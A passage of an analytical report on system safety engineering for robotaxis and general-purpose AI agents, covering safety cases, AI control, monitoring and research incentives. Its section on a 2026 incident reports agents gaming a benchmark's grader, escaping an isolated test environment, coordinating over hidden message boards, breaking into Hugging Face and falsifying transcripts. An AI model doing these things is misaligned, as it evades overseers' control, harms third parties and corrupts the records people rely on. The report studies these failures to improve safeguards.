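An operator has to monitor the system after release to detect such changes. Incomplete records make this harder. In the United States, companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, but they don't have to report miles driven. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

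| What to record | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Whether a human was driving, in the same form for every company | Waymo enters "None" for the driver and Cruise entered "Remote", so a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 reports finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other |
| Damage, separately from towing | In 791 crashes only the robotaxi needed a tow, against 159 for the other vehicle, because companies also tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves |
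| Whether anyone was inside | Jang had to infer this from a question about seat belts |
| Police attendance, in a form that software can read | The written accounts often left it out, and 46 percent of crashes with a named police agency looked unreportable as a result |

The examples in the table come from Jang's analysis of the federal files. Another weakness of the written accounts is that the companies write them. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts by hand and concluded that doing so is unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it followed the companies' wording.

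An operator also needs the software version, road type, speed, weather and time of day for every mile, including the uneventful ones. Without this data, it cannot tell whether a rise in crashes came from an update, a wet month or a new district.

Crash counts alone give a late warning. Based on its recent record, Waymo can expect two or three injury crashes a week at 3.5 million miles a week, so it would probably notice a doubling within a month or so. But it can expect only one serious-injury crash every six months. If that rate doubled, the company would expect four in a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

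Operators therefore also have to track more frequent events, such as emergency braking, near misses, requests for remote help, and conflicting camera and radar readings. They need to check periodically that these events still predict injuries. For example, an update that makes the car brake less readily would reduce the count of emergency stops, which would appear as an improvement on the dashboard even if the car had begun failing to brake for pedestrians.

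## Applying system safety engineering to general-purpose models and agents

Waymo can count injuries per million miles because its cars have one task and drive only where the company chooses to operate. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or operational domain. The same language model may summarise a contract for one customer and act as an agent that deletes files for another. Which of the safety methods that engineers use for cars still work for such a model?

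Suppose a company gives an agent access to its code, email and test servers. Engineers can't list every task that employees will give the agent, but they can list possible losses, such as leaked customer records, a deleted database or damage to somebody else's computers. They can also list what the agent is permitted to access, and these permissions can partly replace the operational domain. An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three actions, and a program can check each one against a rule such as "send nothing outside the company after reading a customer record".

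Statistical testing carries over less well. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a harmful action, the rule of three implies a rate of harmful actions below 0.1 percent, but only for the same mix of tasks, which will change as employees find new uses. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would also mean 1,000 harmful actions.

Several other methods carry over in part.

| Method | What still works | Where it falls short |
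|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers can trace losses back through the agent, its tools and its supervisors | A new model may be capable of things the analysts never considered |
| Redundant safeguards | A second safeguard can catch what the first one misses | An agent may look for gaps in both |
| Monitoring | Software can log every action the agent takes | An agent with enough access may alter the logs |
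| Safety case | Engineers can argue that one deployment is acceptably safe | The argument does not cover the same model with other tools or users |

### Is safety a property of the model?

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about safety by examining the model itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of disasters such as the Challenger explosion to argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and machines. It treats benchmark scores, robustness and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) as properties of a component that are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

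One example is a model that American health providers used to choose which patients should get extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

The Boeing 737 MAX-8 is another example. Boeing argued to regulators that one of the aircraft's subsystems had performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, pilots did not know this, and fatal crashes followed. A developer makes much the same argument when it tests a model as a chatbot and then cites the results as evidence that an agent with access to email is safe.

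Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made perhaps the simplest case for system-level safety in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Someone who asks a language model for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords. The text can be identical because the harmful part is a link that the sender adds later. The model has no way to distinguish the two requests, but an email provider can check the link. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe reached a similar conclusion from real incidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023). The technical problems that alignment researchers had listed described part of what went wrong, but explaining the rest required examining the people and institutions involved.

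Kroll and colleagues also criticise researchers who assume that AI is so new that safety must be reinvented, and they cite Dan Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), the paper cited, seems less extreme than this criticism suggests. It names four research problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, reducing hazards inherent in the model, and reducing systemic hazards, which concern the model's surroundings.

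The best argument for new methods is that a hazard analysis depends on knowing what the system can do. Engineers know what a pump can do before they build it, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a large model's capabilities only after training, and that its behaviour can change with the prompt, further training or the setting. They add that many AI tasks have no established right answer. In those cases, assessors argue that the model is no worse than existing practice, even though that practice may never have been certified as safe.

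Alignment researchers make a different argument, which is that a capable agent may defeat the safeguards around it. A worn brake does not look for gaps in the monitoring system, but an agent might. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way round a safeguard. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

When one agent finds a way past a safeguard, the safeguard still works for nearly all the others unless the agents can share discoveries, in which case that one success may defeat it for everyone. The safeguard's reliability therefore depends partly on whether the model tends to search for gaps and pass them on. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed testing safeguards as if the model were trying to get past them, with a red team choosing how the model attacks.

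These positions are mostly compatible. Engineers need to know a brake's failure rate, even though they can't tell from that alone whether the car is safe. The control tests that alignment researchers propose test a system, since they measure the model together with its safeguards. In STPA, an agent is another controller. Analysts already ask why a human operator might ignore a procedure. They can ask the same about an agent, but they need evidence about the model's tendencies to answer.

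The remaining disagreement is about priorities and whether the model can be a source of danger in its own right. Kroll and colleagues explicitly reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, partly because they think such questions draw attention away from existing systems. That seems too sweeping for agents, because an analyst who refuses to ask what an agent might do on its own initiative leaves out a possible cause of harm.

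### Hazard analyses beyond the model

Researchers have begun to apply the older methods to general-purpose models. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby and colleagues used FMEA and STPA to study text-to-image models. They examined three stages: preparing the data, combining the image model with other models, and using the product.

The researchers found functional, social and ethical hazards in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams. A test that scores the generated images would not reveal, for example, that one team had misunderstood what another team's filter removes. The researchers consider such analysis especially valuable when little is known about the model. Their case study is good evidence that the methods identify plausible hazards, but it did not measure whether acting on them reduces harm.

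In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a threat that worries alignment researchers, an AI agent smuggling sensitive information out of the company that developed it. He started from a published sketch of a safety case for an agent working inside such a company. The main evidence in the sketch that the agent would not smuggle out information was a test in which a red team tried to make a model do so. Mylius listed the unsafe control actions in the system and worked out how some of them could occur. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. For example, an analyst using STPA has to ask whether a warning reaches someone who can stop the agent in time, which no test of the model covers.

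Mylius recommends STPA as a supplement to model evaluations and capability thresholds. His study demonstrates the method but does not include a controlled comparison. A stronger test would be to give the same system to several teams, only some using STPA, and compare the hazards each team finds with the incidents that later occur.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case is tied to a given context, which is awkward for a model with no fixed use. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) therefore has to write a separate case for each context or make one argument that holds in all of them.

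*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes the main arguments for a model's safety. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trusted AI advisers judge it to be safe. The inability argument is the closest to ordinary benchmarking, since a developer supports it by showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks. It is attractive because it applies in every context. But it stops holding once a model becomes capable enough, and it can fail earlier if the tests underestimate what the model could do with more time or better tools.

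Developers of very capable models therefore have to rely increasingly on control measures and the models' good behaviour. Control measures require evidence about a model's surroundings, including networks, monitors and staff. To rely on good behaviour, developers also need evidence about the model's tendencies, which they may get from tests that the model identifies as tests. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the case changes when the system does. They illustrate their templates with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The claims in that example concern one stated use and are much easier to check.

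A model can also cause harm before its release. Developers run agents during training and evaluation, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, so these activities need safety cases too. The most serious known example happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The 2026 Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of them left their isolated test environment and broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, along with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

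The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. According to METR, the instructions made clear that other methods would not count.

ExploitGym's makers estimated that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so a task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved.

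An honest agent gained nothing by giving up. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in Fortune, describes an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors. An agent that admitted failure received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Suppose success is worth 1 and honest failure 0. If d is the probability of being caught and c the penalty, the expected value of cheating is

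(1 − d) − dc

With no penalty, the expected score from cheating is positive unless the agent is certain to be caught. If graders catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be greater than 1 to make that score negative, and if they catch a tenth, it has to be greater than 9. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the behaviour. But the evaluation did not train the model, so the agents must have acquired the tendency earlier.

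Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But their reasoning logs also show that they had read the public description of ExploitGym and expected the grader to check their method as well. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which is probably better evidence of motive than the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed. However, a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

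### Containment, monitoring and the decision to continue

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But they all installed software through one internal service, which gave them a way to communicate and was the weak point in the barrier to the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The shared service was therefore a common cause of failure for tests that were meant to be independent.

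OpenAI had also removed its product safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It let some agents reason for much longer than customers' agents can, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. These choices each make sense for measuring capability, but together with impossible tasks and a shared service, they created a hazard that the benchmark score did not reflect.

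There were warnings well before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
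| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared service unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |

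The entry for 27 June is the most revealing. Responders knew about the message board, but leaders handling the outage a week later did not know it existed or why it mattered. In an STPA, analysts would have asked who needed this information and who had the authority to stop the test. A safety case for the evaluation would have had to include the claim that agents could not communicate or reach the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but by late May its staff had direct evidence against that claim.

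OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved their ability to detect this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The earlier warning would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and staff had decided against doing so after a correct alert on 27 June.

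In response, OpenAI addressed several of these gaps. It now requires such monitoring whenever it evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or trains one with tools. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is training models to report a broken task instead of looking for another way to finish it.

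OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, check safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A safety case for the large run would need an argument that the smaller ones predict its behaviour. That argument may be hard to support, because OpenAI found that some bad behaviour became more common as training went on.

A later episode raises doubts about how well the new arrangements worked. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI supposedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much better at detecting such incidents but was still too slow to stop the run.

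The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27. These would not all have been successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, outsiders estimating how often agents escape would have known about roughly a third of the cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

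### How much was the model's fault?

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. There is evidence for both descriptions.

The best evidence that a model's surroundings matter comes from an experiment after the incident. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This supports Kroll and colleagues, because testing the model alone would have given a very poor estimate of its behaviour in the product.

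The company describes these results as preliminary and does not name the model it tested. That model may not have been the internal research model behind most of the attack, since METR reports that OpenAI had deactivated the research model and closed it to its own researchers. A hundredfold reduction might also not be enough with so many agents. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent had started the main message board.

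Other evidence points to the model. During a training run that contributed to the internal research model, OpenAI found that agents were increasingly sharing data with other agents without permission and probing the test infrastructure. In some cases training had rewarded such shortcuts. Financiarul reports a similar result from an Anthropic experiment. After researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, it was more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment.

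Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent joined quickly, although agents' reasoning showed they recognised the attack as out of scope. Some agents refused to take part, so the same model could behave differently under similar conditions.

METR attributes about 95 percent of the participating agents to the internal research model and 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not report how many agents of each model OpenAI ran, so we can't use these figures to compare how likely each model was to misbehave.

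The agents also tampered with evidence that investigators would later need. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, alignment researchers are right that an agent's tendencies can weaken a safeguard, in this case the record of its actions.

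METR's independence had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

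Still, METR provides independent evidence about the number of agents, their messages and their stated reasons. It did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training or the company's remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the hundredfold reduction, the trends during training and the claim about an earlier alert.

Several changes might have prevented the break-in: agents that stopped when a task was impossible, a software service with no route to the internet, monitoring of the evaluation, or a decision on 27 June to end the test. Better isolation works with any model, including one whose tendencies nobody understands. But a customer's agent often needs the internet and access to other people's systems to do its job. Engineers then have to rely more on restricted permissions, monitoring that can stop the agent quickly, and the model's own tendency to stay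 within its task.

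## Changing what publication and funding reward

Finding the weak point in OpenAI's test environment, or the flaw in Uber's path prediction, would not have raised anyone's benchmark score. Researchers who look for such problems need another way to earn publications and grants. Benchmark designers, conference organisers and funders have all tried to provide one. The few studies of these efforts mostly examine what authors wrote, not whether any system became safer.

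### A benchmark that limits risk

The National Academies committee credits ImageNet with spurring researchers to develop modern deep learning, and it wants new data sets to spur similar progress on safety. Each would divide a task into scenarios with stated severities, and researchers would have to keep a component's risk tolerable for every mix of scenarios within a given range. Any group that can collect and label the data could build such a benchmark.

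The committee does not give a scoring rule, but a simple one would be

max Σ pₛ mₛ wₛ ≤ τ

The sum is the expected harm used earlier to compare detectors A and B, with scenarios as the categories. The maximum is over all permitted mixes, and τ is the tolerable risk, here 0.15. The numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Permitted share | Severity of a miss | Detector E misses | Detector F misses |
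|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 60–90% | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Rain by day | 5–30% | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| Night, away from a crosswalk | 1–10% | 20 | 10% | 3% |

Suppose the usual mix is 84 percent dry daylight, 15 percent rain and 1 percent night. E then misses 1.2 percent of pedestrians and F misses 3 percent. Even after weighting by severity, E has the lower risk, 0.043 against 0.054.

The worst mix is easy to find by starting with the minimum share of each scenario and adding as much as possible of the most harmful ones. This gives 60 percent dry daylight, 30 percent rain and 10 percent night. Under this mix, E fails with a risk of 0.236, while F passes with 0.123. A harm-weighted average over the usual mix would have picked E, which becomes dangerous when winter brings longer nights.

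The organisers also need enough images of each scenario. If F's night result came from 15 misses in 500 images, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 4.9 percent. At that rate, its worst-case risk would be 0.161, above the limit. With 30 misses in 1,000 images, the upper end would be about 4.3 percent, and F would just pass.

A single detector that handles every mix of scenarios may be very conservative, for example by raising false alarms all day to detect people at night. The committee therefore suggests that some methods might adapt to the mix while the system is running.

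### Would it become another score to chase?

Researchers could game this rule. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one, so the organisers would have to assign a severity to false alarms too. Entrants could also lobby the organisers to change the range. If the organisers lowered the maximum share of night scenes from 10 to 5 percent, E's worst-case risk would fall to 0.137 and E would pass without any improvement. The people who set the range and severities should therefore not have a detector in the competition. Insurers, regulators or car makers with records of real driving might be suitable.

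A pass/fail limit gives researchers less reason than a ranking to chase tiny gains. But if the organisers published each detector's margin, someone would soon rank the detectors by it. Entrants would also neglect scenarios that weren't listed. Yu and colleagues suggest a portal where outsiders can submit new failures and get credit for finding them, with the organisers releasing a new version of the benchmark when they add these failures. This would reward researchers for finding hazards, which an ordinary leaderboard doesn't do. Organisers would also need to retire old tests. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have no established way to announce that a benchmark is out of date, unlike software libraries, which have version numbers and deprecation notices.

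Even without gaming, the severity of an error depends on the car. A late detection that would be fatal at 60 km/h may be harmless at 30. The organisers would have to describe a reference car, and a pass would apply only to that car. The most useful output would probably be the miss rate for each scenario, which a car maker could combine with its own severity estimates and driving records. That would improve component research considerably, but the car maker would still have to test the whole car.

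Competitions to prove properties of neural networks show both the benefits and the limits of this approach. According to the National Academies committee, they compare tools on speed, soundness and the size of network they can handle, and have helped advance the field. But the leading tools still competed on tiny images, and the committee judged them orders of magnitude behind current perception models. Researchers made progress on the property the organisers had chosen, but that was still far from what a car needs.

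The committee wants data sets for five kinds of component: those that recognise objects, detect novelty, detect when the system has left its operational domain, learn to control something by trial and error, or model what the user knows. A benchmark for the last kind might test whether software can tell that a driver hasn't noticed a warning. It would be expensive because the organisers would have to study real drivers, but it would cover a part of the system that photographs don't.

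### Impact statements and checklists

Conference organisers can change incentives more quickly, because researchers have to follow their rules to publish. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms, so that researchers would think about consequences before publication. But the incentive was weak, because reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

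NeurIPS dropped its requirement for broader impact statements in 2021 and introduced a checklist that asks authors about limitations, reproducibility and societal impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the 2020 statements and concluded that organisers need to create the right incentives, give clear guidance, and make the process open to discussion. The study describes what authors wrote, but it can't show whether writing a statement led anyone to choose a safer project, because NeurIPS did not exempt a random group of authors for comparison.

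The checklist is still in use. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its Evaluations & Datasets track that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors deserve credit for disclosing limitations. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it also means that an author who has never considered how the system could hurt someone can usually admit it and still publish.

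There is some evidence that checking authors' checklist answers changes what they do. In 2024, authors volunteered 234 NeurIPS papers to be checked by a language model that compared their checklist answers with the papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues report in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) that over 70 percent of survey respondents found it useful and 70 percent intended to revise their paper or answers. Resubmitted papers contained substantive changes. But the authors were volunteers, there was no control group, and the changes concerned reporting standards, not product safety. The researchers also found that authors could get better ratings by inventing justifications.

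### A track for evaluation

NeurIPS also gives papers about data and testing their own track, with separate reviewing guidelines. NeurIPS (2025) described the Datasets and Benchmarks track as a venue for "highly valuable machine learning datasets and benchmarks". The organisers renamed it Evaluations & Datasets for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) counts simulators, user studies, audits and red-teaming as evaluation, and states that a paper need not "beat a baseline". Authors must explain which claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limits.

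This could help the researcher who studies how a whole car behaves near crossings. A reviewer who follows the guidelines can no longer reject his paper just because it does not improve on an earlier paper's score. A paper showing that a popular detection benchmark fails to predict near misses would also fit the new scope.

His data may be a bigger problem. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires new data sets to be available to all reviewers without a personal request. The guidelines allow restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, but a car maker's wish to keep its driving logs secret probably wouldn't qualify. He could still submit an analysis that doesn't introduce a data set, if it gives reviewers enough detail to judge his claims. These rules make research easier to check, but they favour problems that researchers can study with public data.

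*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) states that new data sets must come with a machine-readable description of their biases, limitations, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Reviewers will see a flag on any submission that lacks it. The organisers reject papers without a valid metadata file and may reject those with placeholder text. An automatic report checks that the fields exist and the links work, while human reviewers judge the content.

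An author can probably still satisfy a busy reviewer with a plausible paragraph about limitations that would suit almost any data set. The mandatory checks for data sets do not cover the operational domain that the data represent or the severity of an error in each scenario. Fields for these two items would be harder to fill with generic text.

NeurIPS notified authors on 24 September 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect of the new rules. One useful measure would be the change since 2025 in the share of accepted papers that test an integrated system. An increase in the number of papers with complete metadata would mainly show compliance.

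### Judging papers by something other than scores

ICML has had a track for position papers since 2024, and NeurIPS has had one since 2025. These tracks let researchers publish arguments about how the field should work without presenting a new model or experiment. They give critics of benchmarks a respectable place to publish, and they have produced several detailed proposals that are mostly untested so far.

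Lotfi and colleagues, writing in the ICML track, propose that conferences rank papers in several ways and accept the best from each ranking.

| Paper | Benchmark gain | Evidence about a whole system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Detector tested in a simulated car | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Study of a real car near crossings | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

If the conference ranks papers by average score, it rejects the study of the real car. If it instead takes the best paper in each column, it accepts the study but rejects the paper that did fairly well on both. A conference would therefore probably want to fill most of its places by average score and reserve some for papers with strong evidence about whole systems. Authors would have an incentive to call any simulation a "system", so reviewers would need a minimum condition for the reserved places, such as a test that includes everything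 between the sensor and the brakes.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already uses part of this approach. Lotfi and colleagues report that it judges papers on correctness and significance, without requiring novelty or a benchmark gain.

They also propose choosing at random among papers of nearly equal quality. There is good evidence that reviewers can't rank such papers reliably. At NeurIPS 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same 10 percent of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of these papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. A lottery would therefore sacrifice little accuracy. But it would help a system-level paper only if the paper scored high enough to enter. If the lottery requires a score of six, a paper that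 would otherwise score seven is excluded when every reviewer takes off two points because it has no benchmark result.

Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to judge the idea behind a paper. In his scheme, an author states a claim about how a model works, predicts a pattern that should appear if the claim is true, and designs an experiment to look for that pattern. For example, a researcher might suspect that a detector recognises people partly by the crosswalk beneath them. If so, erasing the crosswalk from images should make the detector miss more people, while erasing an equally large patch of road elsewhere should not. The researcher needs very little computing power and doesn't have to achieve a record score, and an engineer could use the result to write a requirement about detecting people who cross away from crosswalks.

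Authors could game this scheme by running the experiment first and presenting the result as a prediction. Conferences could discourage that by asking authors to register predictions before running experiments. The scheme would also improve knowledge of components more than of whole systems, since a researcher can explain a detector very well without putting it in a car.

Reviewers sometimes accept papers that do not claim to beat existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to detect the fakes. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the field's most cited papers. Training reviewers and giving them more time may therefore matter more than changing the rules. ICML introduced gold and silver designations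 for good reviewers in 2026, and Lotfi and colleagues would also like the best reviews to count as citable publications.

### What funders have required

Funders can cover expenses that a conference cannot reduce, such as access to a vehicle, and they can require a whole-system test as a condition of a grant. DARPA, whose Common Task Framework helped to establish benchmarks, did something similar with its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017. The programme funded methods for assuring physical systems with learned components, and it included companies that supplied systems for trying out those methods.

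One of these systems was an experimental Boeing program that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator under varied conditions and looked for cases where the aircraft strayed from the centreline. They then used their findings to retrain the network, which improved its performance. They measured the aircraft's path rather than the network's accuracy, so the study demonstrated an improvement at the system level, although only in simulation. The National Academies committee credits the programme with a pivotal role in advancing the verification of systems with learned components, but it does not estimate how much of that progress would have happened anyway.

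The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had the clearest written condition. Its 2023 call for proposals, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures, required applicants to specify end-to-end safety guarantees precisely. Applicants also had to support any claim of safety with a mathematical proof or an analysis confirmed by experiments. The partners planned to spend about $20 million, and the first awards, in 2023, came to $10.9 million.

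Such a condition is easier to write than to enforce, because a team can meet it by proving a guarantee about a very small "system", such as a simulated robot in an empty room. A funder could make this harder by having an independent group run the final test, or by asking an integrator to choose the system before the research begins.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. Under the plan, a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the world would check the system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of its surroundings and provide a quantitative guarantee about their risk. This resembles the National Academies' proposed limit on risk, but applies to a system's actions instead of a test score. It requires evidence about the surroundings as well as the AI. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of those surroundings,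 and would not apply in fog, for example, if the model left fog out.

The UK's AI Security Institute offers Systemic Safety Grants for research on risks that arise when organisations bring AI into sectors such as health care and energy. The first round provided £4 million, with up to £200,000 per project. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, focuses on keeping advanced models under human control. Neither programme required every project to test an integrated system, although the Systemic Safety Grants cover topics closer to system safety.

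A prize can attract people whom grants don't reach. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. The eight winners, announced in 2025, included Cybench, which tests whether agents can carry out cyberattacks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text can hijack an agent while it uses tools. AgentDojo tests more than the model alone, but the competition rewarded only benchmarks, so it gave nobody a reason to investigate a finished product in use.

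A prize for releasing a benchmark gives its developers no reason to maintain it. An organiser could withhold half the money for two years and pay it only if the benchmark is still current and an outside engineer can show that it changed a design decision. A company friendly with the developers might exaggerate the benchmark's influence, so the organiser should ask for records from before and after the decision.

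These programmes have produced papers, tools and benchmarks. It is plausible that they also made deployed systems safer, but this has mostly not been demonstrated. A funder could gather better evidence by choosing at random among equally good applicants and then comparing what the funded and unfunded groups work on three years later. That would show whether the money changed researchers' behaviour, which is what a grant can most directly affect.

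### How much research is about safety

The latest count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. A language model classified the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026 by their titles and abstracts, and labeled 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, when 999 of 11,979 papers qualified. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place later in the year.

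The classifier used a fairly narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment and the most capable models. It put papers on reliability, truthfulness and explanation in a separate class, and papers on fairness in another. Work on a pedestrian detector that fails in rain would therefore probably not count as safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that mainly tries to make AI systems do their job in actual use while causing as little harm as possible. This includes work on robustness, explanation, bias, and testing in the settings where people will use a system. Papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to count. Under this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles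 from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research.

Newer figures imply a slightly higher safety share, about 2.8 percent. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10 percent of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

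| Research counted | Years | Definition of safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI research (ETO) | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 2% |
| English-language AI research (calculated from ETO's figures) | 2019–2024 | Broad | About 2.8% |
| Three leading conferences | 2019–2024 | Narrow | 1.9% |
| ICLR and ICML | 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |

For the same years, the broad definition gives a higher share than the narrow one. The 8.3 percent figure is higher than both because it is more recent and covers only leading conferences. The table does not show that safety research as a whole has quadrupled since 2023.

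The counts also can't show that conference reforms worked. The largest jump in the conference data, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent, came between 2023 and 2024, when language models had just become popular products. Researchers may have become more interested in safety and submitted more papers about it. Testing whether reviewers had become more favourable would require comparing acceptance rates for safety papers with those for other papers, but the post includes only accepted papers.

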